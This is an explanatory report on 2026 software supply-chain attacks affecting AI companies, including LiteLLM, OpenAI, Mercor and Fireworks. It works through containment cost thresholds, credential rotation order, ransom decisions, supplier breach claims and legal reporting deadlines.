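A company rarely has time to verify a theft before replacing a stolen credential, because replacing it does little good once the thief has finished using it. Nearly five months after the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) still described its headline count as an estimate that needed independent verification. But after the October attack, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours.

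### When acting is worth the cost

Containment costs money and disrupts work, so a company can't shut everything down whenever someone posts a claim on a forum. It should act when the probability of a compromise (*p*), multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid (*L*), exceeds the cost of acting (*C*), which means when *p* is above *C*/*L*.

Suppose replacing a set of cloud keys would cost $200,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss if someone had stolen them. Replacing them is worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 2 per cent. But replacing keys often can't prevent the whole loss. If a thief would already have copied half of what the keys open, acting now could save only $5 million, and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

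Different measures have different thresholds, as these invented figures show:

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would avoid | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End all staff login sessions | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% |
| Replace the cloud keys | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
| Stop software releases for a week | $500,000 | $5 million | 10% |
| Shut the product down for three days | $4 million | $10 million | 40% |

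A company that put the probability that someone stole these particular keys at 5 per cent would end the sessions and replace the keys, but it would keep publishing software and leave the product running. A rough estimate is enough, since anything between 2 and 10 per cent leads to the same decision. This probability can be lower than the probability that the breach claim is true, because the claim may concern only a supplier's systems.

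Sometimes the choice is between acting now and acting in three days, when investigators expect to know more. Waiting saves the $200,000 if nobody stole the keys, but if somebody did, it gives the thief three days to do damage. If *q* is the share of the avoidable loss that would happen in that time, waiting is better only when *p* is below *C*/(*C* + *qL*). Thieves test cloud keys within hours, so *q* might be 80 per cent, and the company should wait only if *p* is under about 2.4 per cent. If another barrier already stops a thief from using the credential, *q* might be 5 per cent, and waiting makes sense if *p* is under about 29 per cent. OpenAI was in roughly that position with its Mac certificates in 2026.

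### The order of containment

The usual order is to isolate the affected devices, end login sessions, revoke and replace credentials, restrict the release of new code, and warn users. Skipping an early step can undo the effect of a later one.

If a company replaces its keys while malware is still running on a developer's laptop, the malware can steal the new keys too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that the October version of LiteLLM contained a file, cook.pth, which started the malware along with every Python process on the machine. The usual tool for installing Python packages, pip, is a Python program, so an administrator who used it to install a clean version would have started the malware again. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, tells users to delete the malicious files before installing version 1.106.2.

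Isolating a device can also do damage. In November 2025, researchers at the software company GitLab found that a version of the Shai-Hulud worm would try to destroy the user's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm, so disconnecting an infected machine could trigger the destruction. If the machine holds files that aren't backed up, it may be better for responders to switch it off, although they then lose any evidence in its memory.

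Ending sessions is a separate step because changing a password may not log anyone out. After a login, a service usually gives the user's browser or tool a token, then accepts anyone who presents it. In LiteLLM's October breach, the intruder stole a GitHub token of this kind. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's root-cause report, explains that GitHub issues the token after two-factor authentication. The intruder could then make sensitive changes without proving their identity again.

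Companies sometimes issue a new credential and leave the old one working, as the maker of Trivy did before the March attack on LiteLLM. Responders also have to look for credentials the intruder created. If the European Commission had cancelled only the stolen key, the key the intruder added would have kept working.

Listing the credentials to replace is often the slowest part. According to Cornelißen, the October malware took cloud logins, build-system secrets, tokens for AI coding tools, passwords saved in browsers, and the keys to AI services stored in LiteLLM's own database. On a cloud server, it also requested the temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to the server. A company that replaced only its OpenAI and Anthropic keys would have left most of the stolen credentials usable. It makes sense to start with credentials that can create others, because a thief can use them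 to get back in after the company has replaced the rest.

Restricting releases, as LiteLLM did after the March attack, stops an intruder from passing malicious code on to customers. A company that publishes software may have to do this first, since every minute of delay can add victims.

Users need a warning as soon as there is something they can do, because they will keep running the compromised software until they get one. But criminals can exploit an urgent request to update by sending out fake updates. When OpenAI asked its Mac users to update in April and May 2026, it told them to do so only inside the app or from its official pages, and to distrust installers that arrived in emails, messages or advertisements.

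### OpenAI and the Axios attack

On 31 March 2026, one of OpenAI's automated build jobs downloaded and ran a poisoned version of axios, a web-request package. OpenAI was one of many victims. SecurityWeek links the attack to North Korea and reports that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

Malware was especially dangerous in this job because the job signed OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the job had access to the certificate for signing ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps, and to the material for notarising them. In notarisation, Apple automatically scans an app for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks new software without this approval, even if it carries a genuine developer's signature.

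OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the certificate, judging mainly by when the malicious code ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. A thief could have used it to sign malware as OpenAI's software, so even a small chance of theft justified replacing it. To use invented figures again, if the chance of theft was 3 per cent and the replacement cost $1 million, replacing the certificate would be worthwhile if it prevented a loss of more than about $33 million.

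OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April and gave Mac users until 8 May to update. It blamed two mistakes in the job's settings, which identified an outside tool by a label that someone could redirect and accepted new packages without a waiting period. The company then sped up its rollout of several protections, including a minimum age for new packages, software that checks where packages come from, and tighter control of the credentials in its build system.

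### OpenAI and the TanStack attack

OpenAI was still introducing these protections when Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that hijacked TanStack's release system, infected two employee devices. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* dates the attack to 11 May, three days after the deadline for replacing the previous certificate. Neither device had the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

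OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, reports that its investigation found the attackers had entered a limited number of internal source-code repositories that the two employees could read, and had copied "only limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the credentials, reached user data or altered its software.

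But some of the repositories held the certificates and keys that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI says that these signing keys "were impacted" but does not say whether the attackers copied them. SecurityWeek calls them "stolen certificates", which goes further than the company's statement. To contain the breach, OpenAI had to treat the certificates as stolen either way.

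OpenAI's response followed the usual order closely. It isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an outside forensic firm. Although it had no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, it then began replacing them for all platforms, which required only Mac users to update.

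OpenAI didn't revoke the old Mac certificate immediately. It set the date for 12 June, thirty days after the announcement, and gave these reasons:

- It had worked with Apple to block any new notarisation with the exposed material. macOS would therefore stop a fake app by default, unless the user deliberately overrode the warning.
- Immediate revocation could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps, or opening them for the first time, if the apps carried the old signature.
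- A month gave most users time to update through the app itself.
- OpenAI and its partners were watching for misuse and would revoke the certificate sooner if they found any.

The decision was reasonable, but it relied heavily on the notarisation block. Without the block, a thief could have spent a month distributing convincing fakes. Some users would still have been at risk, because criminals who distribute fake apps often include instructions for getting past the warning. A fake sent to only a few people might also have escaped the monitoring. OpenAI also checked every past notarisation under the old certificates and found no unexpected ones, so the attackers had probably not had a malicious app approved before the block began.

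Replacing the certificates also caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with the attack. Mac users had to update before two deadlines only five weeks apart. Some businesses allow only approved applications on their Macs, and OpenAI told them to update any rule that checked the certificate's fingerprint. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user found the Codex app in the bin and suspected a feud between the two companies. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios, which the user had evidently not seen.

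OpenAI might have avoided the TanStack rotation by sooner protecting the employees who could read repositories containing signing certificates. Some of their devices were still unprotected at the second attack, 41 days after the first. Introducing security settings in stages is sensible, since a mistake in them could stop every developer from working, but OpenAI hasn't explained how it ordered the rollout. As with containment, the company should have started with the devices whose compromise would do the most harm, because the new settings take about the same effort on every device. Keeping the signing keys in a separate signing service, where no employee's laptop could read them, would have been safer still.

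### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

OpenAI replaced a certificate that had probably not been stolen. LiteLLM knew that it had published a key and left it working.

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents. Jensen and Wang say that staff soon noticed, replaced the commit with a clean one and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

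Overwriting a commit removes it from normal view, but GitHub can still show it to anyone who has its identifier. Jensen and Wang's report links to this one. Criminals also run programs that search new public code for credentials, so LiteLLM should have assumed that someone had copied the key before staff removed it. Suppose revoking the key would have taken an hour of someone's time, say $200, and could have prevented a $1 million loss. It would have been worthwhile if the chance of that loss was more than 0.02 per cent.

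An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after it appeared. The Agent Platform held an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That evening, the attacker ran build jobs that sent out two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes. LiteLLM apparently didn't notice for the next eleven days. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack* (2026) gives a detailed timeline.

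On 21 October, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", an imitation of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". The change required an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off that requirement. Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, and the attacker could start and approve the release with the two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed this rule as well. Keeping the rule would therefore probably not have stopped the attack, but the attacker would have left another conspicuous log entry by removing it.

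The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and Martin reports roughly 49,000 downloads in that time. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. A user who heard about the attack at 14:20 had less than two hours before the first known tests of stolen Amazon credentials.

LiteLLM could have shortened the exposure window. The Hacker News says that Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. Jensen and Wang say that the company became aware of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the package within about half an hour. If someone at LiteLLM had acted on Machluf's report as soon as it appeared, PyPI might have frozen the package by about 12:35, roughly halving the window. A company that publishes software should have someone on duty at all hours who reads such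 reports and can remove a release.

Once it understood the problem, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure the attacker had not touched. It decided to treat every credential in the company as stolen and revoke them all.

Assuming the worst helped because LiteLLM's first theory was wrong or at least incomplete. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* relays the early explanation that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal system exposed to the internet. Two days after the attack, the root-cause report traced the intrusion to the master key instead. If LiteLLM had replaced only the tokens suspected under its early theory, the master key might still have worked.

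LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images on 23 October. By 15 November it had switched to keyless signing, which uses a temporary key for each release, so there is no permanent key to steal. This would not have prevented the October attack, in which the company's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

### Answering a ransom demand

Replacing a credential works whether or not the thief keeps any promises. A company that pays a ransom for stolen data gets only a promise not to publish it, and may not know whether the claimant has the data.

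A company can ask for proof without agreeing to pay. A good method is to request a list of the stolen files and then choose several for the claimant to send. The company should mix trivial files with important ones so that its choices don't reveal which data it is most worried about. Negotiating may also give investigators more time. But proof that the claimant has the data doesn't show that the claimant has the only copy. A second group stole the Klue data from the Icarus hackers, and paying Icarus would not have restrained that group.

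The company should also contact the police before it pays. They may know whether the group tends to bluff, and they may already have the stolen data from a seizure like the one in the TeamPCP case. The FBI advises against paying but asks victims to report an attack whether or not they have paid.

Sanctions can make a ransom payment illegal. The US Treasury's 2021 guidance on ransomware says that a company may face civil penalties for paying someone under sanctions even if it didn't know who they were. This is a serious problem with a shared name like Lapsus$, because a company can't check the recipient against a sanctions list without knowing who is using the name. The guidance also says that a prompt and complete report to law enforcement would count strongly in the company's favour.

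### Whether payment prevents publication

PowerSchool, whose software many North American schools use for student records, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the thief deleting the data. In May 2025, about four months after the payment, extortionists sent demands to several of its customers, including Toronto's public school board, with samples that PowerSchool said matched the stolen data.

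Other payments have failed. In 2024 the American health-care company UnitedHealth paid $22 million after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. One of the hackers complained that a partner had kept the money, and a different group later published samples of the data. When British police took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit that year, they found data from victims who had paid. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, reported in 2020 that two groups had published the data of paying victims and that another had returned weeks later to demand more. Coveware advises against paying to suppress data, and its advice is more credible because it earns money from these negotiations.

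These cases can't show how often payment fails. Victims rarely announce that they have paid, and if the data never appears, nobody else has a reason to investigate. Uber paid two hackers $100,000 in 2016 to delete data on 57 million riders and drivers, and the data is not known to have been published. The payment became public a year later only because the company's new management disclosed it. Uber's former security chief was later convicted of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding the theft, so even an apparently successful payment can end badly. Measuring the failure rate reliably would require following a representative group of paying victims for several years, and no public study seems to have done that.

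Some companies nevertheless have good reasons to consider paying. An extortion group that makes its living from repeated thefts has an incentive to keep its promises, because future victims won't pay a group known for breaking them. Publication can also cause irreparable harm. If the stolen data included chatbot conversations in which people discussed suicide or domestic violence, delaying publication by even a few months might give the company time to warn those in most danger. The ransom may be small compared with that harm, and it may be negotiable, as it was for the victim in The Gentlemen's leaked chats.

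But paying helps fund attacks on other people, and criminals learn that the company is willing to pay. The company also still has to do most of the expensive work, because it can't trust a deletion video and must replace its credentials and prepare for the data to be published as if it had refused. Most victims seem to find these objections persuasive. Coveware reported that in the third quarter of 2025, only 19 per cent of the victims it handled paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything.

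A version of the containment rule helps with the financial side of the decision. Suppose the demand is $500,000 and publication would cost the company and its users $5 million more than they would lose anyway. If the claimant certainly has the data, paying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of publication by more than 10 percentage points. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that the claimant has the data, paying would have to lower the chance of publication in the case where they do have it by more than 33 points. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out the harm to future victims, which would raise both thresholds.

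Whether to pay also depends on the type of data. Paying for the return of stolen credentials is almost always pointless, because the company can rotate them. It can't rotate model weights, but a thief could sell them privately after taking the ransom, and the company might never find out. The case for paying is strongest for personal data, provided that the claimants have proved they have the data, the company has told the police, and it knows enough about the group to rule out sanctions. Few companies can meet all three conditions before a countdown ends, and a company that can't should refuse to pay and start warning the people whose data may be published.

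## When the breach claim concerns a supplier

An AI company has much less evidence about an alleged breach at a supplier than about one in its own systems, but it must make most of the same decisions. The stolen data may belong to the AI company, but the supplier controls the logs, hires the forensic firm and chooses what to tell customers. When Lapsus$ offered data from Mercor in March 2026, Mercor's customers had to find out whether the data included details of how they train their models.

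### What a customer can do without the supplier's logs

The customer can start by listing the data it has sent to the supplier and the credentials and connections the supplier holds. This takes an hour if someone already keeps such a list up to date, and possibly weeks otherwise. The list gives an upper limit on what a thief could have taken from the supplier.

An AI company can replace the credentials it shares with a supplier and cut the connections between them without waiting for the supplier's findings. For example, AI Stats, a small AI service, rotated its internal secrets after Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced a breach on 19 April, according to AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026). It did not rotate the keys that customers manage themselves, so it advised customers to rotate them.

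The customer should also search its own logs for misuse of the supplier's access. After reports of a security incident at RapidFort, Knox Systems questioned RapidFort's executives and incident response team while running its own investigation. Knox found no evidence that its customers were affected. It could check its own systems, but it had to rely on RapidFort's answers about what had happened there.

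The best questions to ask a supplier have short factual answers. Which systems did the intruder enter, and on which dates? Which of the customer's files were on those systems, and would the logs show whether someone had read them? If the claimant has posted a sample, the customer can search it for its own project names, or for invented records that it gave only to that supplier.

The customer may also have to warn its own customers before it knows much, and it may suspend work with the supplier until the investigation ends.

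### What contracts usually provide

Contracts usually require a supplier to notify its customers of a breach, some within a fixed time such as 24 or 72 hours. The European Commission's 2021 model contract for firms that process personal data on others' behalf requires notice "without undue delay". In either case, the duty normally begins when the supplier becomes aware of a breach. A supplier can argue that an unverified forum post doesn't make it aware of one, so its customers may read about the claim in the press before it owes them notice.

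Time limits also add up. If a cloud host, an AI provider and a software company each take the full 72 hours to pass on a warning, the software company's customers receive it nine days after the host became aware of the problem.

Many breach-notice clauses cover only personal data. If someone steals an AI company's instructions for data labellers from a supplier, the supplier's only duty to report the theft may come from a general confidentiality clause, which may set no deadline.

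The European Commission's model contract also lets the customer audit the supplier at reasonable intervals, or when there are signs that it is breaking the agreement. Large suppliers often prefer to hand over a yearly report from their own auditor. That report may show that the supplier had sensible controls last year, but it can't show whether someone recently copied a customer's files.

Contracts tend to be vaguest about evidence. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" does not clearly entitle a customer to see logs, which may contain other customers' data, and the supplier's lawyers may want to keep the forensic report confidential. An AI company would do better to negotiate a few narrow rights in advance. It should ask the supplier to agree to notify it of any credible public claim within 24 hours, preserve logs from that moment, and share the indicators of compromise and a copy of any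 of the company's data that the thief took.

### The claim against Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TeamPCP published the poisoned versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware let an intruder reach some of the company's systems from that day until 30 March.

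On 30 March, Lapsus$ posted on Telegram that it was selling four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). Hartman lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the group claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes", so it may have described the theft differently in different places.

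The group also posted samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists what appeared to be Slack data, internal ticketing information and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking with contractors. If genuine, this material probably came from Mercor, but two videos don't prove that the group has three terabytes of video. Copying 4.15 terabytes in six days was at least physically possible, since it takes an average speed of about 64 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage.

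Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were investigating. According to ClaimDepot, Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, would not say whether the incident was connected to the Lapsus$ claim, or whether anyone had accessed, copied or misused customers' or contractors' data. Nolan also got no answer to specific questions about the group's claims.

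Mercor had therefore confirmed an attack but not a theft, and some coverage missed the difference. On 4 April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Mercor had found the breach exposed about four terabytes of data, but that figure came from the claimants. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) correctly noted that Mercor had not validated the figure.

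Reports also disagreed about who was responsible. TeamPCP had poisoned LiteLLM, but the offer came from Lapsus$. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* concluded that the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, even though the claim was made under the Lapsus$ name. Since the two groups appear to work together, TeamPCP may have stolen the credentials and someone calling themselves Lapsus$ may have used them. That would fit reports that the intruder got in with a stolen Tailscale login. Mercor's later statements name neither group. The question mattered to Mercor's customers because, if two groups handled the data, both may have kept copies.

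### How Meta and OpenAI responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its current projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to a Wired report that TechRepublic summarises. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April.

The AI companies were worried about their training methods as well as personal data. The Next Web explains that the breach may have revealed how they select training data, what they tell the people who label it, and how they plan their training. Because several competitors used Mercor, one theft could have exposed the methods of all of them.

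Neither Meta nor OpenAI has publicly explained its choice in detail. Mercor later said many of its customers work on their own platforms, which would leave less of their data on Mercor's systems. If OpenAI worked this way and Meta did not, both decisions could have been reasonable.

Meta eventually ended the relationship and attributed the decision to its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. However, Mercor (2026) wrote in its June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". This is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab. Even so, Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation.

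### Contractors and lawsuits

Mercor's contractors could have their data stolen and also lose work. The company has said it handles more than $2 million in payouts a day. If a customer responsible for a tenth of that paused its projects, contractors would lose about $200,000 a day, even though they had not caused the breach.

They also had to protect themselves without knowing what the intruder had taken. Mercor emailed them about the investigation in early April but did not tell individuals which of their data the intruder had downloaded until 25 and 26 June. The first notices went out 87 days after the intruder's access ended.

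Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, the day after its confirmation. HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre page that reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal article, reports at least seven by 22 April. The information allegedly exposed included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One plaintiff, Lisa Gill, alleged that Mercor's poor security had left more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft and fraud.

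SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence, breach of implied contract, breach of privacy and unjust enrichment among the legal grounds. ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that at least one of the suits filed on 1 April targets only Mercor, not LiteLLM's maker or Delve, the startup LiteLLM had used for compliance certification. Mercor can point out that the same attack hit thousands of companies, but the plaintiffs can reply that Mercor decided how much of their data someone with a stolen credential could reach.

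Other allegations concern Mercor's ordinary business. Teiss reports that plaintiffs accuse it of monitoring contractors, sharing their data with clients, and using interview recordings to train AI systems without adequate disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

The claimants' figure for the size of the theft also appears in court filings. The law firm Hausfeld, which sued Mercor on 21 April, cites press reports and court filings that put the theft at several terabytes (*Mercor Data Breach*). Unless a plaintiff has separate evidence, those filings provide no evidence of its size beyond what Lapsus$ posted on Telegram.

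### What Mercor later established

Mercor announced on 25 June that it had completed its investigation and confirmed that an intruder had downloaded data, so Lapsus$ was right that there had been a theft. Mercor said the breach had affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It described the effect on customer information as very limited, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the experts' data for fraud. It offered the affected contractors two years of free credit monitoring.

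This description and the claim of a four-terabyte theft could both be true, though this one sounds much milder. By Nolan's rough conversion, a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. Three terabytes would then hold about 9,000 interviews of 20 minutes each, from fewer than 0.2 per cent of Mercor's experts. Even the 40,000 people in Gill's lawsuit would be less than 1 per cent of those experts.

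One of Mercor's findings conflicts with the claim. The Telegram post offered employee data, but Mercor found that the breach had not affected any. The group may have counted contractors as employees.

Mercor has not said publicly how much data was stolen or how many people were affected. It privately gave each customer the findings that concerned it, so outsiders can't tell whether the thief learned any AI company's training methods. Even a very limited effect on customer information could be serious, because a single document may reveal a method.

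The notice to contractors also leaves some doubt about the cause, because it calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool". That description better fits Trivy, the security scanner that TeamPCP had poisoned five days before LiteLLM. The wording is probably a mistake, since the intrusion began on the day of the LiteLLM attack. But a customer trying to determine which credentials the thief had should ask whether Mercor had also run the poisoned Trivy.

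Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder, but the access lasted about six days and ended on the day Lapsus$ advertised the data. Mercor may therefore have learned of the intrusion from the advertisement. It has since added round-the-clock monitoring, which suggests its earlier monitoring had gaps.

### Fireworks AI and Notion

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Fireworks hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and the investigation linked the attack to a criminal group.

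In the second incident, criminals breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used the provider to reach Fireworks. A person whom Claims Journal describes as familiar with the matter said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify data for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) gives most of the dates.

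| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first breach | – |
| 23 October | Criminals attack the cloud provider | 17 |
| 24 October | They reach Fireworks' development machines | 1 |
| 2 November | Notion receives notice of an incident | 9 |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed customer data | 4 |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an update on both incidents | 3 |
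| By 10 November | Notion publishes a notice for its own customers | 1 or less |

Notion's customers could therefore have waited up to 17 days after the second intrusion. Notion waited nine days for its first notice if it was about the second intrusion, or 27 days if it was about the first. Outsiders can't tell whether Fireworks or Notion was slower without knowing when the cloud provider warned Fireworks.

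After the notice of 2 November, Notion took precautions without waiting to hear that customer data was involved. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks, deleted all its data there, and disabled Insights, so its customers lost a feature.

Once the data was deleted, a returning intruder could not take it. But a supplier's investigators may need the files to work out what the intruder read, and four days later Notion had to begin another investigation of its own. Before asking a supplier to delete data, a customer should check that it has a full copy of what the supplier holds and the supplier's logs of who accessed it.

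### OpenAI and Mixpanel

A year earlier, OpenAI had itself disclosed a breach at a supplier, the analytics company Mixpanel. OpenAI used Mixpanel to record how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected dataset. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

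The dataset took 16 days to arrive, but it was much more useful to OpenAI than the supplier's assurances. OpenAI could now list what the attacker might have: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites, and user or organisation numbers. It could also say that the breach had exposed no chats, passwords, access keys or payment details. OpenAI told users that they didn't need to change their passwords but should watch for convincing fake emails, which was useful advice because the attacker had their names and email addresses.

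OpenAI still had to correct the notice, which originally described the people affected as users of its API, the service that lets programs call its models. On 19 December, 23 days after publication, OpenAI added that they also included some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer website. It said it had already notified these people individually.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services during the investigation and later stopped using the company. It also began security reviews of its other suppliers. By then the theft was well established, and an analytics tool is fairly easy to replace. Meta's decision about Mercor was harder because Meta had to decide before Mercor had confirmed any theft, and because people's work depended on the decision.

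### When to suspend a supplier

Suspending a supplier stops new data from reaching it but can't recover data that a thief has already copied. Suppose an AI company has sent a supplier one gigabyte a week for two years. A four-week suspension would keep four gigabytes out of the supplier's systems, but about 104 gigabytes would already be there. The suspension would be more valuable if the next month's data concerned an unannounced model.

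If Mercor's dates are right, the intruder lost access before the press reported Meta's pause, so the pause probably prevented little or none of the theft. Meta couldn't have relied on this at the time, because a supplier that has just taken six days to remove one intruder may well have missed another.

The claim may also be false. On 23 June 2026, Notion learned that someone was offering a large set of its data for sale. Pyykonen (2026), in *Security update (July '26)*, reports that Notion and an outside partner found the seller's materials to be fabricated and that no customers were affected. A business that suspended Notion as soon as the offer appeared would have cut its staff off from their own documents because of a false claim.

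Suspending suppliers after a breach may also discourage others from disclosing theirs. According to Hartman, Mercor was the first company to confirm publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had led to a breach of its systems. Within days it faced lawsuits and had lost Meta's work, at least temporarily. Another supplier could reasonably conclude that it should say nothing for as long as possible. But silence would not have protected Mercor for long, because Lapsus$ had already named it. Suppliers also have less reason to spend money on security if they never lose business after a breach.

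A customer can reduce this problem by giving suppliers a reason to report claims early. It could promise in the contract to keep working with a supplier that reports a claim within a day and answers factual questions within three days, and reserve the right to suspend one that doesn't.

In most cases, the customer should cut connections and replace shared credentials as soon as a claim looks plausible, because both steps are far less disruptive than a second theft. If the supplier confirms an intrusion, the customer should also stop sending it sensitive data. Contractors can often continue work that stays on the customer's own platform, and paying them during a short pause would prevent much of their lost income. A full suspension is justified when the supplier can't show that the intruder is out of its systems, or refuses to answer.

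## When the law requires a company to report

A contract may require a supplier to warn its customers of a breach, but the law determines when a company must tell regulators, investors and the people whose data was stolen. Depending on the law, the time limit for reporting starts when the company has reason to believe a breach happened, when it is reasonably certain of one, when it decides that the incident matters to investors, or when someone is hurt. Under the main reporting laws, a posted breach claim alone does not start the time limit.

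| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | What it covers | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Reasonable certainty of a breach | 72 hours | Data-protection authority, and the people affected if their risk is high | Personal data | Yes |
| California's breach law | Discovery or notice of a breach | 30 days | The people affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Listed data, such as a name with a passport number | Yes |
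| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | The company's decision that an incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Any cyber incident important to investors | Yes, though banks have sought its repeal |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Awareness of a severe incident or an exploited weakness | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Security of software and devices | Yes, since 11 September |
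| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Harm involving the most capable models | Yes |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Awareness that a model is involved | Five days for stolen weights | EU AI Office | Serious incidents, including stolen weights | Yes, but voluntary |
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured | Yes |
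| RAISE Act (New York) | A finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Same as SB 53 on weights | No, from 1 January 2027 |

### The GDPR's 72 hours

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company that becomes aware of a personal-data breach has 72 hours to notify a data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

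The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, considers a company "aware" of a breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). If the company first hears of a possible breach from an individual, a journalist or another outsider, it may investigate for a short period before the reporting deadline starts to run. The EDPB sets no fixed length for this period, but expects it to be longer than usual only in exceptional cases. If a company ignores a forum post and the claim proves true, a regulator can treat the delay as a failure to notify.

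In one EDPB example, a criminal demands a ransom, and the company becomes aware of the breach once it has checked its systems and confirmed the attack. In another, an outsider reports having accidentally received a customer's data and provides evidence, and the company is aware immediately.

A claim with a good sample falls between these examples. If the sample contains records that only the company and its suppliers hold, the company should probably consider itself aware as soon as it has matched them, even if it doesn't know how they got out. If every record also appears in infostealer collections, as emirking's 30 OpenAI logins did, the data probably came from users' own devices and the company may have no breach to report. That changes if someone has used the logins to enter accounts, because the intruder has then reached data the company holds.

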